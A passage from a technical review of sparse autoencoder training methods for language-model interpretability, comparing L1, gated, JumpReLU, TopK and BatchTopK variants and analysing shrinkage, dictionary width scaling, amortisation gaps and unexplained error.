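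But penalising the strengths does not always increase the error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* added such a penalty to gated SAEs for GPT-2 small. Unexplained variance outside PC1 fell from 15.7% to 14.6%, while L0 rose from 56.8 to 59.9. The extra active features may account for the lower error, but any added shrinkage evidently did little to increase it. The penalty also made training more reproducible. Among the 50 most important features, the share that reappeared in runs with different random starting values rose from 11% to 98%.

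### Which features needed the largest corrections

Under the simple theory, fine-tuning should raise every feature's average activation by about λ/2, so weak features should need larger factors than strong ones. How often a feature fires should make no difference. The Pythia-70m researchers tested both predictions on layer 5, using the version of fine-tuning that also adjusted the decoder and leaving out features that almost never fired.

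| Correlation with | Factor | Increase in average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Log of activation strength | −0.71 | −0.08 |
| Log of firing frequency | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Strength, holding frequency fixed | −0.50 | 0.38 |
| Frequency, holding strength fixed | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The results for strength partly support the theory. Weak features did need larger factors, and the increase in average activation had almost no overall correlation with strength. But among features of similar frequency, average activation increased more for stronger features, where the theory predicts no relationship.

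Frequency clearly mattered, contrary to the prediction. Features that fired more often needed larger corrections by either measure. Regression dilution does not explain this, because it mainly affects rare features and fine-tuning with a frozen encoder cannot correct it. The decoder bias can increase shrinkage for frequent features, but noticeably only for dense ones.

Differences in how much activations vary might explain more of the pattern. The best factor raises a feature's average activation by (λ/2) × E[f]²/E[f²], which equals λ/2 only if the feature always activates with the same strength. If rare features have many weak, accidental activations and a few strong ones, this increase is smaller for them, and fine-tuning would raise them by less even if the penalty had shrunk every activation equally. Comparing the spread of activations in rare and frequent features would test this.

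## Training methods that avoid shrinkage

Correcting the activations of a trained SAE doesn't change its feature directions, which were also shaped by the L1 penalty. Since 2024, researchers have mostly changed the training instead, so that the sparsity pressure determines which features are active but not how strongly they activate.

### Gated SAEs

In an L1 SAE, one encoder output does two jobs. Whether it is positive decides if the feature is active, and its size sets the activation. Only the decision needs a penalty, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the encoder of their gated SAE two paths:

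gate = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

f = ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag) where gate > 0, and 0 elsewhere

Two separate encoder matrices would increase the SAE's parameters by half. Gated SAEs avoid this by making each row of W_mag the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number. For each feature, both paths then use the same encoder direction but can have different scales and biases, and the gated SAE has only two more parameters per feature than an L1 SAE.

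The feature in the earlier example has a reading of about 2 when present and, because of interference, between −1 and 1 when absent. With a gate bias of −1 and a magnitude bias of 0, a gated encoder outputs 0 for a reading of 0.9 and 1.5 for a reading of 1.5. A plain ReLU encoder with a bias of −1 would output 0.5 for a reading of 1.5.

The training loss has three terms:

||x − x̂||² + λ||ReLU(gate)||₁ + ||x − x̂_gate||²

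The L1 penalty shrinks the positive gate values, but it does not directly shrink the feature strengths in f, which come from the other path. The last term is the error of a second reconstruction, x̂_gate, which the decoder makes from the gate values alone. Without this term, the gate bias would get a gradient only from the penalty, because the on/off step passes no gradient back from the main reconstruction. The bias would then keep falling until the feature never fired.

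The second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its error trains the gate but not the feature directions. Without the freeze, the decoder would partly adapt to shrunken activations. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze it in a one-layer model, the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered got worse. Removing the learned scale between the paths also hurt performance slightly, as did giving the paths separate matrices, even though this added parameters.

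On the same one-layer model, gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than L1 SAEs at every L0 tested, and their relative reconstruction bias γ was close to 1. They also did better at all the sites tested in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, and at many of these they needed about half as many active features to recover the same share of the loss. The L1 SAEs were given 50% more features to offset the extra compute used in gated training. Some of the advantage may come from weak activations that an L1 SAE could drop after training, which would lower its L0 with little effect on the reconstruction.

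Running the decoder twice can increase the compute for each training step by as much as 50%. Total training time usually rises much less, because most of that time is spent producing or loading the activations.

Gated SAEs can also be hard to tune. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained gated SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-1B. In the residual stream, about 63% of the features were dead at an L0 of 125, despite resampling. At the MLP output, increasing λ first lowered L0 to about 14, but increasing it further raised L0 to about 20. These SAEs used the decoder directions in the encoder and were trained on only about 58 million activation vectors, a fifth of Bloom's training data, so a longer run with a separate encoder might work better.

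Wieciech and colleagues' remedy is to let features take negative values, so that one direction can represent two opposite properties. At half the width and the same residual-stream site, almost no features died, and reconstruction was at least as good. However, raters in a blinded check could seldom say how a feature's positive and negative sides were opposites, so many of these features may need two unrelated descriptions.

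### JumpReLU

Because its two paths share their directions, a gated SAE is equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a different activation function, JumpReLU. This function outputs zero for any reading below a threshold θ and leaves larger readings unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later trained the thresholds directly, one per feature, with a penalty on the number of active features:

||x − x̂||² + λL0

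Training θ is difficult because a slight change in it has no effect on most tokens, so the gradient for a single token is zero. But the average loss over a large dataset changes smoothly with θ. Raising θ slightly switches off the few activations just above it, which lowers the sparsity penalty by λ for each one and usually increases the squared error. If a feature's direction is perpendicular to the others, the best threshold is √λ, as in hard thresholding.

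To estimate the effect of changing θ, training uses only tokens whose readings fall in a narrow window around it. If the window is too narrow, it contains few tokens and the estimate is noisy, but if it is too wide, it includes tokens that a small change in θ would not affect. After rescaling the activations, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a width of 0.001 worked well across models and layers. The penalty acts only on the thresholds, so the other parameters learn from the reconstruction error alone.

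The main test in the JumpReLU paper used SAEs with 131,072 features on Gemma 2 9B, which is not a small model. At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs (described below). Preliminary runs on Pythia models gave very similar results, but the paper does not include them.

Each training step takes about as much compute as for an L1 SAE. However, the window width and starting threshold are new settings to choose, and reaching a particular L0 still takes several runs at different λ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also describe a penalty, λ(L0/target − 1)², that avoids this search by pulling L0 towards a chosen value.

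JumpReLU SAEs also have more dense features than gated SAEs. Fewer than 0.06% of the features fired on over 10% of tokens, but in a dictionary of 131,072 that could still be 78 features, enough to account for about eight of the features active on an average token.

### TopK

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest encoder activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is k. It trains on the squared error without a sparsity penalty, so nothing rewards smaller activations and there is no shrinkage. Gao and colleagues took the method from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey.

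Setting L0 directly saves tuning runs and makes comparisons fairer. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the penalties for GPT-2 SAEs were meant to give an L0 of 64, but the L1 SAEs ended up at about 49 and the gated ones between 55 and 61, while the TopK SAEs had exactly 64.

Gao and colleagues found that, with 32,768 features, TopK's normalised MSE was lower than L1's at the same L0 and about equal to that of gated SAEs. The errors in this comparison were roughly 40% to 60%, which is typical of their GPT-4 runs and much higher than the errors for GPT-2 small. TopK did best in their GPT-2 comparison, which used 131,072 features and measured next-token loss. The gap between TopK and L1 also widened as the dictionaries grew.

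TopK also removes many weak, accidental activations. Gao and colleagues automatically described GPT-2 features as short token patterns. At similar L0, the patterns for TopK features captured over 1.5 times as large a share of the activations as those for L1 features, with only slightly more false positives.

The main drawback is that every token gets the same number of features. A token with little to represent still has k active features, some of them probably spurious, and a complicated token cannot have more. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing only the average number per token would be better.

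Features can also die during training. A feature outside the top k gets no gradient, so one that never ranks high enough stays dead. Chaudhry and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, 14% of the 4,096 features in a Pythia-70m dictionary died at k = 32. The auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead features largely solves this problem.

Finally, k has to stay well below the dimension of x. At k = 512 in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the SAEs learned many dense features, and the effects of individual features on the model's output became harder to interpret.

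### BatchTopK

BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features per token, k. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the nk largest activations across the batch, so some tokens can have more than k active features and others fewer. After training, a single threshold replaces this selection, because otherwise a token's features would depend on the other tokens in the batch. The threshold is the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches.

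An example with three tokens shows how the methods differ. Suppose the dictionary has three perpendicular directions, and the encoder measures the strength of each exactly. With λ = 1, the L1 SAE lowers each measured strength by 0.5. The JumpReLU threshold is 0.5, and k is 2 for TopK and BatchTopK.

| True strengths | L1 | JumpReLU | TopK | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0.3 | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 0 |
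| 2, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.5, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0.2, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 0 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Total squared error | 1.64 | 0.14 | 1.10 | 0.14 |

All four methods have an L0 of 2. TopK is as accurate as JumpReLU on the token with strengths 3, 1 and 0.3. But it keeps a feature with a strength of 0.2 in the second row and has to drop one with a strength of 1 in the third, and the dropped feature causes most of its error. The L1 SAE keeps the same features as JumpReLU, so its extra error of 1.50 comes entirely from shrinkage.

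Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, tested BatchTopK on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 features trained on a billion tokens. At an L0 of 32, it mostly had lower normalised MSE and next-token loss than TopK. With 12,288 features, it also beat JumpReLU at every L0 they tried. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but preserved the model's predictions better only at the lowest L0, 16.

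In these tests, tokens had from one to more than 80 active features. Those with the fewest were mainly the special tokens that mark the start of a passage, which carry little information. BatchTopK still needs the auxiliary loss for dead features, and L0 can drift from k on text that differs from the text used to estimate the threshold.

### Penalties that flatten for strong activations

Another approach keeps a penalty on activation strength but makes it level off. If the penalty on an activation a is λs(a), the best value for an isolated feature of strength g satisfies

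a = g − (λ/2)s′(a)

where s′ is the slope of s. For L1 the slope is always 1, so every active feature loses λ/2. If the slope falls as a grows, strong features lose less. The table gives the best activations with λ = 1.

| Penalty s(a) | Activation when g = 3 | Activation when g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a (L1) | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| √a | 2.85 | 0.70 |
| tanh(a) | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| a/(a + 0.2) | 2.99 | 0.92 |

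Penalties that approximate the count closely tend to be steep near zero, which makes it hard for an inactive feature to switch on. With the penalty a/(a + 0.2) and g = 1, the loss is 0.83 at the best activation and 1 at zero, so the feature should be active. But at zero the penalty rises with slope 5 while the squared error falls with slope 2, so gradient descent leaves the feature off. The slope of √a at zero is infinite, so with that penalty the problem arises however strong the feature is.

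In early 2024, a researcher used the a/(a + 0.2) penalty to train SAEs on layer 1 of GPT-2 small, with settings close to Bloom's. The loss also penalised features that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. Three of the five SAEs had a lower L0 and MSE than Bloom's, and one of the three had a 6% lower L0 and a 30% lower MSE.

The term for rare features kept features from dying, and the new, flatter sparsity penalty reduced the number of active features. With the new penalty alone, at least half the features died and the MSE was several times higher than with both terms, much as with L1 alone. With L1 and the term for rare features, the MSE was similar to that of the new SAEs, but L0 was about twice as high.

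However, one of the new SAEs had seven features that fired on more than a fifth of tokens, while Bloom's had none. Several of the seven tracked a token's position in the passage, and the researcher thought some of the densest features probably had more than one meaning. A penalty that levels off does little to discourage such features, because once a feature is strongly active, increasing its activation adds almost nothing to the penalty. The researcher did not systematically compare the features' interpretability with that of features trained with L1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite Anthropic's experiments with a tanh penalty to illustrate why L0 and loss recovered do not fully describe an SAE's quality.

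A penalty that is too gentle near zero leaves too many features active. Another researcher tried a smoothed step function on a small transformer trained to play the board game Othello. The step rose gradually between activations of 0 and 10, and its slope at zero was only about 0.01. In the best SAE trained with it, 38 features accurately indicated the state of a particular square, compared with 29 for L1. But on average, a third of all its features had activations above 1, so the code was hardly sparse.

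### A joint remedy for shrinkage and dead features

Chaudhry and colleagues argued in May 2026 that shrinkage and dead features have a common cause: heavily overlapping feature directions, which make the ideal code too unstable for a one-layer encoder to follow. Some features then end up with negative readings on every token. Their adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE) changes the penalty in two ways:

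½||x − x̂||² + λ₁Σwᵢfᵢ + λ₂||f||²

The squared penalty makes the best code change more smoothly with x. Its coefficient of 0.0001 is too small to cause noticeable shrinkage by itself. The weights wᵢ scale each feature's L1 penalty according to a running average of its activation. In the paper's settings, a feature four times as active as a reference group of very active features has a weight of 0.5, while a feature 1% as active as that group has the maximum weight of 10.

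This average combines strength and frequency, so a rare feature gets a large weight even if it fires strongly. The method therefore seems likely to move shrinkage from common features to rare ones rather than eliminate it. Training starts with equal weights so that features have time to become established.

The table compares the AEN-SAE with TopK on Pythia-70m. Each cell gives explained variance followed by the share of dead features.

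| Approximate L0 | TopK | AEN-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 68.0%; 2.3% | 63.2%; 6.6% |
| 32 | 76.0%; 13.9% | 71.9%; 1.3% |
| 128 | 90.4%; 12.0% | 85.4%; 3.1% |

The AEN-SAE kept more features alive than TopK at the two higher L0 values but always explained less variance. The gap in explained variance was larger on Llama 3.1 8B. At an L0 of about 128, the AEN-SAE explained 47% of the variance with 39% of its features dead, while TopK explained 66% with 80% dead. None of the SAEs used an auxiliary loss or resampling, so TopK had far more dead features than it would in normal use.

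The AEN-SAE still had some shrinkage too, about 5% at an L0 of 128 on Pythia-70m by the same rough correction as before. Its norm ratio was 0.876, while the missing variance alone would give about 0.92. The method is a promising alternative when dead features are the main concern, but these results give no reason to prefer it for reconstruction.

### Lower error does not guarantee better directions

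With real activations, nobody can check whether the SAE with the lower error has also found the right directions. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic data instead, with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features per input. In the table, "match" is the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions, so 1 is perfect. Each cell gives the L1 result first, then the TopK result.

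| True features | L0 | Explained variance | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 67; 60 | 66%; 81% | 0.98; 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 77; 60 | 63%; 65% | 0.97; 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 63; 60 | 43%; 40% | 0.78; 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 87; 60 | 27%; 40% | 0.37; 0.18 |

With 3,072 features, both methods found the true directions, and TopK reconstructed the inputs much better. With 6,144, explained variance was nearly equal, but the L1 dictionary was much closer to the true directions. Explained variance didn't reflect this advantage because the L1 encoder produced suboptimal activations. When Choi and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed and searched for the best activations for each input, explained variance rose to 87% for L1 but only 70% for TopK.

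These results are a reason not to judge dictionaries by reconstruction alone, but they don't show that L1 finds better directions in language models. In a similar test by Rajamanoharan and colleagues on a one-layer model, gated dictionaries were slightly better than L1 ones. Choi and colleagues also note that it is unclear which synthetic setting is most like real activations.

Their own method uses L1 but removes the shrinkage before it can affect the decoder. For each input, an iterative solver finds the code that minimises the L1 loss. The method then keeps the active features, refits their strengths without the penalty, and updates the dictionary using the refitted values. An extra term discourages features active on the same input from having very similar directions. The method recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings. On real vision and language models,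 dictionaries from different runs matched 17.6% better than the average for six types of SAE. However, the method needs a separate optimisation for every activation vector, while an SAE needs only one pass through the encoder.

### What recent work uses

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU are now common choices. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses TopK to avoid L1 shrinkage. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for every SAE and switches to a fixed threshold after training. OpenAI has released TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small, and SAEBench provides L1, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of matching widths for Pythia-160M.

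L1 is now used mainly as a baseline. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares it with BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK on Pythia-160M. Matryoshka BatchTopK is a variant in which smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one must also reconstruct x. The JumpReLU SAEs in that study are trained towards a target L0 of 80 or 160, which removes the need to search over λ.

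For a new dictionary on GPT-2 small or Pythia-70m, BatchTopK is a sensible default. It gives direct control over the average L0, and it outperformed TopK and JumpReLU in the GPT-2 comparison. But Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability, so the features still need checking.

### When an L1 dictionary is still a reasonable choice

The best reason to use an L1 dictionary is that a suitable one already exists. Researchers who use Bloom's SAEs, for example, can build on earlier work with the same features. A new dictionary would have different features, which would need new descriptions.

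If shrinkage lowers a feature's activation by about the same amount on every token, the texts that activate it most strongly stay in the same order, so they are still a good guide to what it represents. Shrinkage is a bigger problem when researchers compare the strengths of different features, because weak features lose a larger share of their activation, or when they put the reconstruction back into the model.

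In such cases, upgrading the existing dictionary may be enough. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* describes a method that copies a published SAE and replaces its ReLU with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, shared by all features. For an L1 SAE, this function starts out identical to ReLU. Further training adjusts the function and the weights while holding L0 at its original value. The method adds 20 parameters and takes 4 to 25 minutes on a consumer GPU.

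The upgrade lowered the reconstruction error of L1, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, including Bloom's. For L1 SAEs, a control with a fixed curve showed that most of the gain came from the curve. But the training can change the encoder and the feature directions, so anyone relying on existing feature descriptions should check that the features still fire on the same text. A more cautious option is to freeze the encoder and decoder and learn one scaling factor per feature, which leaves the directions and the choice of active features unchanged.

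## What limits the variance a dictionary captures

TopK SAEs have no shrinkage, but in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, TopK SAEs with 64 features active on each token still leave 14% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained in GPT-2 small and 11% in Pythia-70m. Some of this error comes from features that are missing from the dictionary or excluded by the sparsity limit. Some comes from an encoder that computes poor activations, and some may come from structure that a sum of a few directions can't describe well.

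### Wider dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares eight L1 SAEs on the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 small. All eight used the same λ and 300 million tokens of OpenWebText. The paper reports squared errors without dividing them by the variance, so only their ratios are informative.

| Width | L0 | MSE | Change from previous width |
|---|---|---|---|
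| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | −18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | −15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | −14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | −10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | −9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | −9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | −6% |

Rising L0 accounts for some of the improvement in the first few rows, but after that L0 is nearly flat and the gains keep shrinking. All eight errors fit, to within about 0.02, a constant of 0.95 plus a term that falls by 27% with each doubling of dictionary width. If that fit held at all larger widths, 83% of the widest dictionary's error would remain however wide the dictionary became.

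This is probably too pessimistic, because the widest dictionary was trained on the same number of tokens as the narrowest, though it needed about 18 times as many by Gao and colleagues' estimate for GPT-2. The constant also includes shrinkage, which widening a dictionary does not remove.

Much of what a narrow dictionary misses is specific content, such as a particular phrase. The 1,536-feature SAE has a feature for the phrase "make sure" that has no close match in the 768-feature SAE. On tokens where this feature fires, the narrower SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the wider SAE's error is only 0.29 higher. The paper found a similar pattern on average across all 657 features of the wider SAE that had no close match in the narrower one.

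Other features in wide dictionaries are combinations of simpler ones. The same paper reports a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the 49,152-feature dictionary. Using about four of its 2,304 directions per feature, this SAE explained 55% of the variance in those decoder directions. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into directions for science, famous people, German and a few others. A narrower dictionary could also represent a token about Einstein, but it would need more active features. Part of the benefit of width is therefore that one feature can replace several, which lowers the error at a fixed L0 without adding any new underlying features.

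Reconstruction becomes worthless as a goal at infinite width. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature, because it could have a direction for every possible vector. Dorrell reaches a similar result for L1 dictionaries, which keep splitting the data as they widen until each distinct direction in the data has its own feature.

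### A joint law for width and L0

The main width curves in Gao and colleagues' paper are for GPT-4, not GPT-2. For TopK SAEs with n features, k of them active, they fitted the normalised MSE at convergence as

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The logs are natural, and this γ has nothing to do with the measure of reconstruction bias. The first term falls as the dictionary widens. The second does not contain n, so no amount of width reduces it.

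For n = 32,768 and k = 32, log n is 10.40 and log k is 3.47. The first exponent is −0.50 + 0.90 − 0.18 − 1.51 = −1.29, which gives 0.275. The second is −1.32 − 0.29 = −1.61, which gives 0.199. Adding the two terms, the SAE leaves about 0.47 of the variance unexplained. The second term, about 0.20, would remain at any width.

| Width | Normalised MSE, k = 32 | Normalised MSE, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
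| 32,768 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Quadrupling the width from the first cell lowers the error by 12%, and quadrupling the number of active features instead lowers it by 17%. Increasing either one also makes increases in the other more effective, because γ is negative. Halving the part of the error that depends on width takes a dictionary about 71 times as wide at k = 32, but about 23 times as wide at k = 128.

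The law holds only while k is small compared with the dimension of x. In GPT-2 small, dense features start to appear around k = 256, and by k = 512 width affects the error much less. With that many active features, an SAE can reconstruct x well by learning the directions that explain the most variance and using them on nearly every token, much as PCA would.

### What GPT-2 small's own figures suggest

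For GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues report that the error falls roughly as the width to the power −0.26. Each doubling of the width therefore reduces the error, or at least the part that depends on width, by about 16%. The GPT-4 law gives a reduction of 11% at k = 32.

Of the two released TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 mentioned earlier, both with 32 active features, one leaves 18% of the normalised variance unexplained and the other, which is four times as wide, leaves 15%. If the whole error scaled as width to the −0.26 power, the wider one would leave only 12.5%. The figures would fit if about 8% of the variance stayed unexplained at any width. This is a rough estimate from two points, and rounding alone could move it anywhere between 5% and 11%, but it suggests a floor well below GPT-4's 20%.

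### The part that width does not remove

Gao and colleagues added the constant term because their fits were substantially worse without it. They had not expected to need it, because a large enough SAE can reconstruct anything, whereas a language model's loss cannot reach zero because text is partly unpredictable.

Their tentative explanation is that activations contain a range of components, some with much less structure than others. To simulate the least structured kind, they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random Gaussian vectors. The error fell in proportion to width to the power −0.04. At that rate, making a dictionary 128 times as wide removes only 18% of the error, compared with 72% at GPT-2's rate. On a plot covering a realistic range of widths, the error from such a component would be hard to tell from a constant. "Irreducible" error is therefore best read as error that does not fall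 noticeably at any width anyone has trained.

Nonlinear features may also limit the variance a dictionary captures. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, consider them alongside noise and cite earlier work that found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. If a quantity is spread evenly around a circle, eight evenly spaced directions with one active at a time leave 5% of its variance unexplained, and sixteen leave 1.3%. Letting two neighbouring directions be active together removes the error completely. A circle therefore needs more width or a higher L0, but it doesn't impose a minimum error. Structure spread over hundreds of dimensions is much harder to capture, because no manageable set of directions comes close to every point.

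### Why larger models need wider dictionaries

Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes in the GPT-4 family, keeping k at 32. Larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same normalised MSE, and their error fell more slowly as width increased.

This is probably because a more capable model distinguishes more things. If it has more underlying features, a dictionary of fixed width covers a smaller share of them. Each token may also involve more features at once, in which case holding k at 32 forces the SAE to leave more out. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. For Pythia-70m, the result suggests that a modest width may be enough and that the GPT-4 law may not predict the score well.

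### Why one linear layer cannot find the best code

An SAE with the right dictionary directions still reconstructs badly if its encoder computes the wrong feature activations. The amortisation gap is the extra error from computing each token's code in a single encoder pass instead of solving for the best one. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every input activation.

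A standard encoder, made of one linear layer and a threshold, is not expressive enough to always find the best sparse code. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves this for N underlying features, at most K of them active at once, compressed into M dimensions. If K is at least 2 and M is smaller than N but large enough for exact recovery to be possible in principle, the encoder must have a non-zero amortisation gap, which measures how far its codes fall short of the best ones.

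The encoder's N readings are a linear function of an M-dimensional vector, so they lie in a flat region with at most M dimensions. The correct codes spread across all N dimensions, and setting negative readings to zero cannot turn the readings into those codes. The smallest case is the earlier example with three directions 120° apart in two dimensions.

The theorem covers every possible combination of K features but does not give the size of the gap on the combinations that actually occur. That gap could be small if features that interfere badly rarely fire together.

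### What better inference gains

On synthetic data, a dictionary can capture much more variance than it does with its encoder's activations. Choi and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed and searched for better activations. On data with 3,072 true features, this raised explained variance from 66% to 89% for the L1 SAE and from 81% to 92% for the TopK SAE. Better activations help little when the dictionary is bad. On data with 12,288 true features, where both SAEs had learned mostly wrong directions, explained variance went from 27% to 25% for L1 and from 40% to 42% for TopK.

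The gains on real language models have been smaller. O'Neill and colleagues trained three kinds of encoder on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each with a dictionary of 16,896 features.

| Encoder | L0 | Normalised MSE |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer with ReLU | 35.7 | 0.061 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 31.1 | 0.055 |
| Iterative solver, 100 steps | about 18.6 | 0.070 |

The MLP had a 10% lower error with 13% fewer active features, but its encoder has more than eleven times as many weights. The solver's higher error is hard to interpret, because its codes were about half as dense and O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned it for this scale. They also tested whether a stronger encoder would produce less interpretable features, a common worry. A language model described 500 features from each method, and a second instance used the descriptions to predict where the features would fire. The median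 score was 0.83 for the MLP and about 0.6 for the other two.

Each of these encoders was trained with its own dictionary, whereas Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and changed only the inference, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. They replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search that repeatedly adds the feature best aligned with the remaining error and readjusts the coefficients of the active features. With the same number of active features as the original encoder, this reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5%. A greedy search can miss the best code, so the best possible reduction may be larger.

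Solving for the codes throughout training does not seem to raise explained variance much either. Choi and colleagues' method reached 93% on Pythia-160M with about 110 active features, and they describe its reconstruction across models as similar to that of ordinary SAEs. The method depends heavily on correcting shrinkage. When they left out the step that refits the active features without the penalty, they needed a much larger λ to reach a similar L0. About 9,800 of the 12,288 features then died, and explained variance fell to 69%.

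Better inference probably gains less on real models for the same reason that refitting does: real dictionaries leave out more of the underlying features.

### Uneven frequencies

Training can also fail to find directions that the dictionary has room for. Choi and colleagues varied how unevenly their 3,072 synthetic features occurred. A TopK SAE with 60 active features explained 82% of the variance when all features were equally common, but only 52% when the frequencies followed a steep long tail, with a few very common features and most of them rare. The average cosine similarity between its directions and the true ones also fell from 0.98 to 0.75.

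The dictionary had as many features as the data, so its width did not limit the variance it captured. The paper's own method explained 98% of the variance on the long-tailed data, although it used about 103 active features. Concepts in web text are also very unevenly distributed, so an SAE trained on a real language model may well have unused capacity too. Without knowing the true directions, though, it would be hard to tell unused capacity from a dictionary that is too narrow.

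### Error that a linear map can predict

Engels and colleagues looked for patterns in the error vector, x − x̂. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors, used 150,000 of them to fit a linear map that predicts the error from x, and tested the map on the rest. They call the part of the error that the map predicts linear error and the remainder nonlinear error.

Missing features can explain why a linear map can predict the SAE's error from x. If the dictionary lacks a feature whose direction is perpendicular to everything it does contain, the error includes the whole component of x along that direction, which a linear map can extract. Errors from an encoder that switches features on and off at the wrong times are much harder to predict this way.

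The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. If an SAE leaves 20% of the variance of x unexplained and the map predicts half of that error, the remaining, nonlinear error is about 10% of the variance of x. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, and a linear probe on x explained 70% to 95% of the variation in squared error across tokens.

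Wider dictionaries had less predictable errors. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as width increased, and almost all the improvement came from a drop in linear error. We would expect this if linear error contains the missing features and widening the dictionary gradually adds them. In some other layers, nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width. Gradient pursuit barely changed nonlinear error, which counts against the idea that this error comes mostly from the encoder, unless the greedy search makes similar mistakes.

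Two further tests by Engels and colleagues support the distinction. In the first, they trained separate SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of one dictionary's error. The SAE for linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained and the one for nonlinear error left 59%. The nonlinear-error SAE's features were also about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction but small. In the second test, they used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations, whose true features they knew, and added known amounts of noise. Noise added to the input showed up mainly as linear error that a wider SAE could not remove, and noise added to the output showed up as nonlinear error. The method did not work on sums of random vectors, so it depends on how real feature directions are arranged.

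### Could the map just be undoing shrinkage?

If reconstructions were only too short, the error would point the same way as the input x, and a linear map could predict it without finding any missing features. Engels and colleagues studied SAEs that use JumpReLU or TopK, but still found that the Gemma SAEs' reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the inputs. They therefore measured the cosine similarity between the predicted error and x. If the linear map were only undoing uniform shrinkage, the similarity would be near 1, but it was about 0.5.

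This check needs more care with an L1 SAE. L1 lowers every active feature by a similar amount, so the missing vector is not exactly parallel to x. If the features are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the two vectors equals the average feature strength divided by the root-mean-square strength, which is 0.89 for a token with strengths 3 and 1. Shrinkage alone would give 0.5 only if the strengths varied a lot, so a value of 0.5 would still be evidence against shrinkage as the main cause, but weaker evidence than for the SAEs in the study.

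### The same tokens stay difficult

Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs of different widths on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with an L0 of about 60. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well, though less well when the widths were further apart. Larger dictionaries mostly reconstruct poorly the same tokens that smaller ones do, so training a small dictionary can help forecast which text a larger one will reconstruct badly.

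All these results come from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B), and no one seems to have published a replication on GPT-2 small or Pythia-70m. The "make sure" example is weak evidence that the last finding also holds for smaller models, because both GPT-2 dictionaries had higher errors on those tokens, including the one with a feature for the phrase.

Repeating this on GPT-2 small would take little compute, because the map has only 768 inputs and 768 outputs, and 150,000 tokens are plenty to fit it. The fit has to exclude the first position, whose massive activations would otherwise dominate it. Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 positions of each passage because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues saw the same trend in GPT-2 and suspect that later tokens contain more features. For an SAE trained on 128-token passages,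 dropping 200 positions would leave only positions beyond its training range, so a cutoff of 20 or 30 would make more sense.

### Which cause to suspect

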